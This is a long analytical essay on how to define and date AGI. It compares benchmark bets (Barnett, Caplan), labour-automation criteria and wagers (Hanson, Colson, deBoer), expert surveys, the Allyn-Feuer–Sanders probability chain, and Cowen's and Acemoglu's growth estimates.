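Less than a year before he bet against Caplan, Barnett had been sceptical himself. In April 2022 someone wrote on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, a fellow AI researcher who shared his doubts, replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in which they offered to bet up to $1,000.

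They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one of them would happen in time:

- an average above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- more than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a single model trained with more than 10<sup>30</sup> calculations or $1 billion worth of hardware
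- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed
- a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 2030 they wanted 3 to 1 in their favour, so the bet made sense only for someone who saw at least a 75% chance of two or more milestones being met by then. A reader objected that this didn't contradict the original claim, since someone can give dangerous AI a 30% chance and still refuse a bet that requires 75% confidence.

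Two people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's bet on longer AI timelines. By November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Barnett already thought he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December. On the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?*, Barnett explained that he had expected AGI too late and hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. He said that if he had extended past trends, he would have seen that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. He also noted that random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and that even 80% wouldn't show great competence.

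Both men conceded well before the deadline, and they were right to, because two results would probably have settled the bet. OpenAI reported a score of about 95% on a sample of MATH in 2024. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal.

### Where such tests stand in 2026

When he offered the bet, Barnett thought there was a "huge gap" between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy. Whenever AI mastered one benchmark, he wrote, somebody usually invented a harder one. Inventing harder ones has since become more difficult. When Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, Tier 4 of FrontierMath, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%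 on a corrected version. Fourteen months after the test appeared, Epoch AI declared it saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

Errors in the tests now add to their difficulty. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues found mistakes in more than half of the virology questions they checked. Barnett's MMLU milestone required a score over 80% in every subject, so an AI that knew virology perfectly might still fall short.

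A labour economics midterm is much easier than FrontierMath, and a current model would very probably get an A on it. But nobody seems to have published a 2026 model's results on six of Caplan's exams, and skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee that an AI will give the particular explanation he wants.

### What went wrong with the base rate

In January 2023, before Caplan had any reason to think he would lose, a reader of *AI Bet!* objected to always predicting that much-praised new technologies will disappoint. If ninety-five out of a hundred disappoint and five transform the economy, someone who predicts disappointment every time will be right ninety-five times but miss all five that matter.

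Caplan's long winning streak doesn't show that he can recognize exceptions to his rule. If each of his 23 bets had a 95% chance of success, he would win them all about 31% of the time without that ability. One loss doesn't show that the rule is bad for a bettor, either. If he made a hundred even-odds bets of $500 and won ninety-five, he would earn $45,000. But an investor, a government or a student choosing a career has more to lose from missing the internet than from taking a few failed inventions seriously.

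A base rate is also only a starting probability, which evidence should change. Suppose Caplan gave AI a 5% chance of being an exception, and a jump from a D to an A within three months is twenty times as likely if AI is an exception as if it is a disappointment. The odds that it is an exception then go from 19 to 1 against to 20 to 19 in favour, slightly better than even. Caplan did something like this when he called GPT-4 "the exception that proves the rule". He can fairly say he changed his mind faster and more publicly than most sceptics.

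His larger mistake was to apply the base rate to the wrong question. Technologies "underdeliver" when customers get less from them than the sellers promised. Caplan bet on the narrower question of whether language models would improve at written exams, and there was already a record of how quickly they were improving. Barnett had made much the same mistake a year earlier. Hanson's argument from past automation booms has a similar weakness, since a history of disappointed investors is little evidence of how fast a particular program is getting better.

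### Exams and jobs

Caplan is unusually well placed to reply that passing an exam isn't the same as doing a job. In *The Case Against Education* (2018) he argued that employers pay graduates more mainly because a degree is a sign of intelligence, diligence and conformity, and much less because students learned anything useful. If he is right, employers value an A in labour economics mainly for the other qualities of the people who tend to get one. A language model can get the A without having them, and may be unable to keep track of a project for a month or notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

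Caplan also spells out exactly what he wants to know in each exam question, which can be answered in a few sentences and has a model answer. An economist at work, by contrast, often has to decide what the question is, find data and persuade colleagues who disagree.

The reply is sound, but it also applies to the D. In January 2023 Caplan anticipated the question of who cares how ChatGPT did on his midterm, and answered, "I care." If an A means little for the economy, the D wasn't evidence that people were exaggerating AI's economic importance.

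Caplan told The Guardian that he now expected larger economic effects from AI, and sooner. But he had been expecting very little, so the effects could be ten times as large and "still not be huge". He pointed out that telephones took about eighty years to provide reliable calls to Europe, and recalled that for several years he couldn't use the backspace key in email. In a later post, *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he still expected AI to take decades to work its "ultimate magic", like electricity or the internet.

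Later evidence fits this distinction between exams and economic effects. GPT-4 got its As in the spring of 2023, and Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no change in the pay or hours of Danish chatbot users by the end of 2024. Another reader of *AI Bet!* had said he would be much more willing to bet on work with a clear economic value, such as marketing copy or television scripts. Such a bet would have been closer to what Caplan and the enthusiasts disagreed about, but harder to settle, because a script can't be graded against an answer key.

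## Dating AGI by the share of human work automated

Hanson prefers to judge AI by jobs rather than exams. Under the labour-automation criterion, AGI arrives when machines do most paid human work. This is a higher bar than AI that matches people across most intellectual work, because it includes physical jobs and requires machines to be doing the work, not just capable of it.

Economists have good reasons to like this criterion. A job combines many tasks, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. Suppose a bookkeeper's month has twenty steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a program gets each step right 95% of the time. It will finish the month without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). The program would score 95% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) that graded each step separately, but the firm would still need the bookkeeper.

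Employers also won't keep paying for work that fails. A firm that replaces its staff with a machine that can't do the job will lose customers or hire people back, so employment figures reflect the results of many private trials by people with their own money at stake. Official statistics are also hard to game. Developers can train a model on questions similar to a benchmark's, but AI companies have little influence over the monthly household survey behind the US employment figures.

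Some people who expect change sooner also use economic tests. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Matthew Barnett and his colleague Ege Erdil debated when American economic growth would pass 5% a year, presumably because of AGI. Barnett expected this around 2035 to 2040, and Erdil around 2055 to 2060.

### Hanson's bet with Barnett

Besides his exam bet with Caplan, Barnett has a bet with Hanson about which kind of machine will replace human workers. Hanson expects brain emulations to come before "de novo" AGI, meaning AI that people program or train from scratch rather than copy from a brain. They will settle the bet when US labour force participation falls below 10%. Hanson wins if emulations contribute more to economic output than other AI at that point, and Barnett wins if other AI contributes more.

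Participation is now about 62%, so roughly five in six people in the workforce would have to leave it. That trigger is extreme, but it suits the bet, because settling when either technology "arrived" would have required Hanson and Barnett to decide whether a chatbot that passes Caplan's exams counts as AGI. If five sixths of the workforce leaves, something has very probably replaced those workers, and Hanson and Barnett only need to determine what it was.

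Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, much as they can move an old program to a new computer without knowing how it works. Since then, language models have become products with sales of tens of billions of dollars a year. Brain emulation has advanced more slowly. In 2024 researchers published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is still far from a working emulation.

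Barnett asked Metaculus forecasters about the bet in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. By October 2024, 71 forecasters had collectively given Hanson a 3% chance of winning. Their forecast is weak evidence of when they expect mass automation, because the bet is triggered by an event rather than a date. A long wait would help Hanson by giving brain scanning time to catch up.

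Hanson could also lose under these terms even if emulations did come first. He has suggested that the next era of growth might give way to another within a year or two. If participation took longer than that to fall below 10%, some other kind of AI might be producing more than emulations by the time he and Barnett settled the bet.

### The dispute with Daniel Colson

Hanson's dispute with Daniel Colson, founder of the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, has a set date and a much lower threshold. The two debated on Twitter in 2023 how AI would affect jobs, and Colson suggested a question to measure the effect. Traders on Manifold are now betting on it: *In 20 years, will the employment:population ratio for prime-age Americans be below 70%?* The official monthly figure for the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have a job will settle it in 2043.

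Unlike labour force participation, this series would show mass unemployment. The age range also leaves out most students and pensioners, so the figure doesn't fall just because the population ages.

The share was about 80.5% in early 2023. For it to reach 70%, about one in eight of these workers would have to lose their jobs without anyone taking their place. AI isn't the only thing that could cause such a large drop. The share was below 70% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs, and it dipped just below 70% in April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. Another pandemic in 2043 could decide the question in Colson's favour.

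In May 2026 traders put the chance of a fall below 70% at 50%. This estimate is probably unreliable. Very few people have traded on the question, they use play money, and one of them argued for a fall by citing an employment figure of 60.2% for February 2023, which covers everyone over 16, including pensioners.

In 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer challenged Scott Alexander, a blogger who expects AI to change the world soon, to a bet on similar statistics. DeBoer would win only if every condition on his list for a "normal" economy held on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* includes two conditions about work. Unemployment must be 18% or less, and labour force participation among people aged 25 to 54 must be at least 68%. Traders on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* gave the participation condition an 87% chance in April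 2026.

These limits are very generous to deBoer. If participation fell to 68% and 18% of participants couldn't find work, about 56% of the age group would have a job (0.68 × 0.82). DeBoer could still call that economy normal, even though Colson's threshold would have been passed long before.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) shows how much the date can depend on the definition. It reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labour").

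The combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For every occupation, the dates were 2037 and 2116.

This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first.

The survey didn't ask about adoption, which complicates the seemingly obvious explanation that adoption would be slow. AI Impacts defines full automation of labour as the point when machines "could be built" to do any occupation. According to the wording quoted in *AI Impacts Survey*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, it told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. Respondents may have let adoption affect their answers anyway, since it is hard to imagine a world without accountants and not picture the firms and clients that would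 have to give them up.

Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that the survey assigns versions of a question at random, so only chance determined which group a person was in. The questions did differ in other ways, though. People who forecast full automation had first estimated when machines could do several particular jobs, and considering real jobs one by one may have reminded them of difficulties. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, attributes the gap to how AI Impacts framed the questions.

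The later date is also less reliable. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. A date 93 years away depends heavily on the shape of curve the analyst chose.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, reports that the date for every task had moved to 2042 and the date for every occupation to 2098. AI Impacts still couldn't explain the gap, now 56 years. It had written to 19,874 addresses and kept 1,580 answers for the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because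 those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws on.

In both rounds, respondents expected full automation to take about four times as long as high-level machine intelligence, counting from the year of the survey (93 years against 24, then 74 against 18). When Hanson complained about the inconsistency in 2019, he put the ratio at about two to one. The wording of the question also shifts the forecasts more than events have. The forecast date for machines being able to do every task became 19 years earlier between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes the date 56 years later.

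Other definitions of AGI give different dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll of researchers by the news site Cybernews. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
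| 103 researchers, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 22% say it already exists, and 24% expect it within two years |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms even a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
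| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

These are different groups of people, so the definition doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, Tyler Cowen, who thinks AGI has already arrived, and an economist who expects it around 2100 might agree completely about what current models can do.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives one of the most sceptical estimates. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who are outside Hanson's circle, entered it in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Allyn-Feuer, who has a doctorate in bioinformatics, was then directing AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders, an applied physicist who had won prizes in forecasting tournaments, worked at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion.

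The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be in large-scale use by 2043 and cost less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent labour. Self-driving vehicles wouldn't meet this definition even if they eliminated every driving job.

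They listed ten steps that must all succeed. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded, so multiplying the ten probabilities gives the chance that they all do.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the steps above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
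| Firms build cheap, capable robots on a large scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The first two steps, which concern only what the software can do, multiply to 24%. Nearly all of the pessimism comes from the later steps, which concern cost, robots, factories and politics. Someone who defined AGI by ability could therefore accept most of this table and still report a chance sixty times its overall estimate.

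The lowest number, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> calculations a second, and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in fifteen years, which would leave computers about 1,000 times less cost-efficient. To make up the difference, AGI would have to need no more than a thousandth of the brain's computation. They gave an 80% chance that its needs lie within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. If those needs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that they are at least a thousand times lower than the brain's is about 17%, close to the figure in the table.

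The final answer therefore depends heavily on the brain estimate. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought that 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. If the same bell curve were centred there, the 16% would rise to roughly 75% and the final answer to nearly 2%. Cheaper AI would also need fewer chips and power stations, which would raise the 46%.

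Critics usually object that long chains like this one underestimate probabilities, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump even odds at each of six stages of the Republican nomination race, which implied about a 2% chance of winning, and Trump won. If a candidate gets through the first three stages, the forecaster has misjudged him and should raise his odds for the last three. People often don't make this adjustment. They also dislike giving any single step a 98% probability, and they tend to overlook other routes to the same result.

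Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but denied that they had ignored parallel routes or failed to condition on earlier success. They had kept the steps general so that no particular algorithm was necessary. They had also assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than the present one, but thought it would also be more likely to regulate AI and to go to war over it.

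This reply answers the charge of carelessness, but some problems remain. It isn't clear that AI must learn faster than humans, because if one system took eight years to learn surgery, its owners could copy it to every hospital the next day. Small errors in the same direction also compound over ten steps. If every probability in the table moved halfway to certainty, so that 60% became 80% and 90% became 95%, the product would rise from 0.4% to 12%, just inside the range of about 10% to 45% that the contest's judges gave before reading any entries. The estimate of 0.4% is probably several times too low, though a reader who accepts the demanding definition should still consider 2043 an early date.

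### When people move to new work

The criterion is ambiguous because "human work" changes over time. In 1800 about three in four American workers farmed, and fewer than one in fifty do now. Machines have taken over most of what those farmers did. If "human work" means the jobs of 1800, America met the criterion generations ago, yet most adults still have jobs.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, as summarized by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, describes an economy in which machines do the vast majority of tasks and people move to monitoring and checking them. If enough of that work needed doing, employment could again remain normal while machines did most of today's tasks. Anyone who dates AGI by the share of work automated therefore has to say whether machines must take over the tasks of a particular year or whatever people are doing at the time. Hanson and Barnett's trigger uses the second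 definition, which is much harder to meet.

The employment rate also doesn't measure how much people work. The US government counts people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week. If everyone with a 40-hour job instead spent four hours a week checking machines, nine tenths of human labour would disappear and the employment rate wouldn't change.

Laws and preferences could also keep participation up. A state can require a licensed human pharmacist even if she is no better than a machine, and many parents will want a human teacher at any price. Education and health care employ more than a fifth of American workers, or about 13% of all adults. If people kept those jobs and machines did everything else, participation would stay above 10%, and Hanson and Barnett could not settle their bet.

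### What a benchmark can detect first

Benchmarks show what a system can do much earlier than employment figures do, because a laboratory can test a model before releasing it.

This matters most for dangerous abilities, because an AI system can do harm without being able to do a whole job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish catastrophes in which AI does ordinary work in bulk from those in which it does one exceptional thing once, such as designing a deadly virus. In the second case, the AI's price and its usefulness in an office don't matter. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' 2023 survey announcement made the same complaint about both of the survey's milestones, arguing that AI could kill everyone before anyone observed either of them.

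Hanson's preference for job statistics therefore depends partly on his view of takeoff. If AI's influence builds up across the whole economy, as he expects, the share of work it does is a good measure of that influence. But if one project pulled far ahead in secret, as Yudkowsky feared, employment would look normal until very late.

Job statistics can reveal weaknesses that benchmarks miss. If a model had excellent scores but no effect on employment after ten years, it would probably be failing at something the benchmarks didn't test, unless law or habit was keeping people from using it.

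Forecasters can also use intermediate measures, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, even if it replaces nobody. Portfolio reports that experts on one panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%.

Sales are another measure, and Hanson also bet that the GPT line of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave him a 1% chance of winning, according to the related questions listed beside Barnett's. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $2 billion by the end of 2023, so Hanson almost certainly lost, even though total American employment showed no visible effect from the technology at the time.

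## Cowen's case for powerful AI and slow growth

When OpenAI released its o3 model on 16 April 2025, Tyler Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously," in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He told doubters to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. But he wrote that AGI is "not much of a social event per se", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. He expects AI to raise annual American economic growth by about half a percentage point, roughly from 2% to 2.5%.

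Cowen can hold both views because he defines AGI by ability. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), a summary of an interview that July, he was using what he considers the original definition, under which AGI is a system that matches experts on intellectual tasks and passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. A machine can do both without taking over anyone's job, and o3 was nowhere near AGI under the labour-automation criterion.

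The AI researcher Gary Marcus called Cowen's announcement "half-assed". In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus (2025) also complained that Cowen pays little attention to sceptics, including economists such as Daron Acemoglu. Growth since April 2025 is evidence of AGI's economic effects only if o3 was AGI; otherwise, slow growth since then only shows the effects of weaker systems.

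### The Industrial Revolution column

Cowen first set out his growth forecast in an August 2023 Bloomberg column, which he excerpted in the Marginal Revolution post *The economic impact of AI*. He compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which economic historians typically regard as the most important event for living standards. British growth averaged only about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, a period often considered the take-off, and about 2.4% in the strongest period, from 1831 to 1873. Each step had to wait for others. For example, a steel factory might need a railway nearby, and the railway companies had to agree on a gauge.

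Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and a half of a percentage point to annual American growth. That is a lot over a lifetime. Income per person that starts at $80,000 and grows at 2% a year reaches about $215,000 after fifty years, but at 2.5% it reaches about $275,000.

The British figures also support a higher forecast. Growth roughly quadrupled between the two periods, and quadrupling today's 2% would give 8%. Cowen bases his forecast on the growth rate in this history, while Hanson uses the size of the increase. But the increase took about seventy years, which is consistent with both men's view that the change will come slowly.

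Cowen's other evidence was the rise of Korea, China and India, which brought many potential researchers into the world economy. Yet American growth has been lower recently than it was in the 1960s, so he concluded that extra intelligence does little for growth. The comparison is incomplete because nobody knows how far American growth would have fallen without those researchers. If new ideas get harder to find, as many growth economists think, a country needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

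### Why the slow half of the economy gains weight

Cowen set out nine numbered points in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (3 February 2025). He began with the Baumol effect, or cost disease, which William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A barber takes about as long to cut hair as his grandfather did, but he earns far more, because otherwise he would take a job in a factory, where output per worker has risen. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people still want haircuts, a growing share of their spending goes to barbers, and the economy depends more on work whose productivity hardly rises.

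Cowen thinks about half of the American economy will be slow to become more productive with AI. In a late 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that government consumption was 18% of the economy, health care almost 20% and education 6 or 7%, plus an unknown share for nonprofits. He expected institutions that fail to use AI to take perhaps thirty years to disappear and be replaced. In the February post, he offered to take an AI developer to a university faculty senate meeting to convince him that such institutions change slowly.

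Cowen's total is probably too high because he counted some of the slow half twice. A public school counts as both government and education, and many American hospitals are nonprofits.

Suppose output per hour grows at 1% a year in one half of the economy and 4% in the other, and total hours worked stay constant. The whole economy then grows at 2.5%. If AI raises the fast half's rate to 10%, overall growth rises to 5.5%, but the fast half's products become about 8% cheaper each year relative to the slow half's. If people buy only about 4% more of them each year relative to other things, they spend a shrinking share of their money on the fast half.

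| Years | Fast half at 4%: its share of spending | Fast half at 4%: growth of the economy | Fast half at 10%: its share of spending | Fast half at 10%: growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 46% | 2.4% | 39% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 43% | 2.3% | 30% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 39% | 2.2% | 22% | 3.0% |
| 40 | 36% | 2.1% | 15% | 2.4% |

AI adds three percentage points to growth at first, but only 0.3 after forty years, even though the fast half still improves by 10% every year. This is why Cowen wrote that better AI makes the problem worse. The result depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If they bought 8% more whenever the price fell by 8%, the fast half would keep its share and growth would stay at 5.5%.

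But the Baumol effect alone doesn't explain Cowen's forecast of half a point. Over the first thirty years in the example, AI adds an average of about 1.8 points to annual growth, more than three times his forecast. For AI to add only half a point at the start, it would have to raise growth in the fast half from 4% to just 5%. Cowen's forecast therefore also depends on other obstacles slowing even the industries that adopt AI eagerly.

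Patel also questioned whether the slow half of the economy would stay slow. Barbers are expensive because there are only so many workers, he argued, but AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that the cost disease is one case of a more general problem. When one input becomes plentiful, the others become more important. Most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, he said, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

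### Drug trials, weak links and the value of intelligence

Cowen next argued that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines would depend on how fast the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator, approved them. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and ten to test and approve. Making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 15 years to 10.5, and making it a thousand times faster saves less than six months more. Cowen noted that energy shortages and workers who dislike AI can have the same effect as regulators. In July 2025 he repeated the argument in an interview, which he quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, and added data shortages and "human stupidity" to the list.

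He then gave a stronger version of the argument, the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model a single weak part can ruin the whole product. Suppose an AI drafts a contract and a person negotiates it, and the deal works only if both succeed. If the AI succeeds 99% of the time and the person 80%, the deal works 79% of the time. Improving the AI to 99.9% raises that only to 80%. Cowen expects humans to be the weakest part soon, so much of a better model's extra intelligence will be wasted when it works with people.

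But if the person is the weak link, her employer has a strong reason to let an AI negotiate too. The O-ring model explains why a slightly better AI is worth little while people have to take part, but not how long they will have to. Cowen made an exception for specialized calculations that machines do without people, and his argument weakens as that exception covers more work.

He also noted that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, and took this as a sign that adding intelligence to the economy doesn't raise output dramatically. But wages are a poor guide to intelligence's effect on output, because they reflect what a worker is worth to her employer. Someone who invents a vaccine, for example, captures only a tiny part of its value.

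The post's fourth and fifth points are about how long people take to absorb a new technology. Cowen doubted that economists could learn much about AI from standard growth models, since AI resembles extra workers, extra machines and better technology all at once. He compared AI to some Star Trek technology that "fell into our backyard". Experts on the spread of inventions know that it usually takes longer than sophisticated observers expect. Cowen's example was electricity, which took forty years, though he thinks AI will spread faster. He told Patel that he trusts AI researchers on what AI can do and experts on the spread of inventions on how quickly it will spread, but thinks each group is badly wrong about the other's subject.

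### The 2% habit

Cowen's sixth point was that growth is "remarkably smooth". North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, but he saw few years in which growth was very far from 2%, even counting wars and the Great Depression. He admitted that he couldn't explain this, and said that anyone else who couldn't explain it should distrust forecasts far from 2%.

Income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate since the late nineteenth century, but before industrialization, incomes hardly grew for thousands of years. Patel gave the example of a farmer in 2000 BC, who would have had every reason to think that 2% growth was impossible. Cowen answered that he and the farmer would have agreed that it would take a long time. They would have been right, but assuming that growth will continue at its past rate doesn't help predict when that rate will change.

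Patel also mentioned China, which grew by around 10% a year for decades. Cowen replied that China started from an income of about $200 per person. A poor country can copy what richer ones already do, but America has no country ahead of it to copy. Still, China's growth shows that slow government offices and crowded schools don't necessarily limit a country to 2% growth.

### Half a percentage point, from 2023 to 2026

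Cowen's seventh point was his forecast of half a percentage point a year, which he called "very much a guess". He told Patel that people wouldn't notice much difference in any given year, but that the difference would be enormous over thirty or forty years.

In an interview with Joel Hellermark, published as Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen said that better software and inventory management raised American productivity growth by about half a point between 1995 and 1998, "so we know half a percentage point gain is possible." AI is a much better technology, but he thinks adoption limits the gain. His figure is close to economists' estimates for total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. Growth in output per hour rose by more than twice as much in that boom, so the precedent could support a forecast of a full point or more.

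Cowen repeated his growth estimate in January 2026, again arguing that half of the economy resists change, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026). The same summary mentions a country singer whose studio income fell to nothing in 2025 because songwriters had switched to AI samples. In May 2026 he told a conference in New York that human bottlenecks would limit AI to raising growth from about 2% to 2.5%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He expected new jobs in running experiments and collecting data for AI, and he expected some elite professionals to lose status. Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026), published in Fortune the next day, reported his view that the main problem would be adjustment, not mass unemployment.

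Cowen's forecast is still at the top of the range he gave in August 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model available, even though models have improved enormously since. Leaving it unchanged makes sense if human adoption is the only limit on growth, but that would mean even a very large improvement in AI adds almost nothing to growth. This is a much bolder claim than saying that people adopt technology slowly.

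It would also take a long time to show that Cowen is right. American growth varies by about two percentage points from year to year. If each year's growth were independent of the others, economists would need more than sixty years of data to tell an average of 2.5% from one of 2% with the usual statistical confidence. He could be proved wrong sooner, since several years of growth at 6% would be hard to reconcile with his forecast.

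### Acemoglu's smaller estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects much less than Cowen. In a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he used a result called Hulten's theorem. If part of an economy becomes slightly more efficient, the gain to the whole is roughly that part's share of output times the improvement. For AI, this gives

gain in total factor productivity = share of output from tasks AI takes over or assists × average cost saving on those tasks.

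Acemoglu took existing estimates for the inputs. About 20% of tasks in the American economy are exposed to AI, and firms can profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, so the affected tasks account for about 4.6% of output. Experiments with early language models suggested savings of about 27% on labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on the whole cost is about 14.4%. The gain is 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66% over ten years. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, roughly an eighth of Cowen's forecast. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to a little over 0.5%, because AI will probably save less on tasks that are harder to learn.

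The formula is sound for small changes, but its result depends on inputs that describe the models and prices of about 2023. If half of all tasks were exposed, and firms automated half of those and saved half of the labour cost, the ten-year gain would rise to about 6.7%, or 0.65 points a year, slightly above Cowen's number. The formula also leaves out new kinds of products and faster scientific research, where AI enthusiasts expect most of the benefit.

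The same reasoning explains why even a huge improvement in one industry can have a small effect on the whole economy. A post on the blog Conversable Economist (2026) describes what would happen if AI made all software free. Americans spend about 2% of their national output on software. If firms used no more software than before, they would save that 2% and could spend it on other things. If they used more, as in the example with the fast and slow halves, total output would rise by about 4%. Spread over ten years, these gains would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, still below Cowen's forecast.

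### What interest rates say about AGI

In his eighth point, Cowen wrote that "current prices are not forecasting any kind of very rapid transformation", even though traders know about AI. In July 2025 he noted that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, was worth $4 trillion, while most other companies traded at ordinary prices relative to their profits.

Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, had made a version of this argument in January 2023. They looked at real interest rates, meaning rates adjusted for inflation, because these should rise whether people expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. Someone who expects to be much richer next year has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has even less. Both save less and try to borrow more, which lets lenders charge higher rates.

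A standard formula for this, the Ramsey rule, is

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer having money now (including because they might die), *g* is expected growth, and *σ* measures how much they want to keep their spending even over time. With *ρ* at 1%, *σ* at 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30%, it would be 31%.

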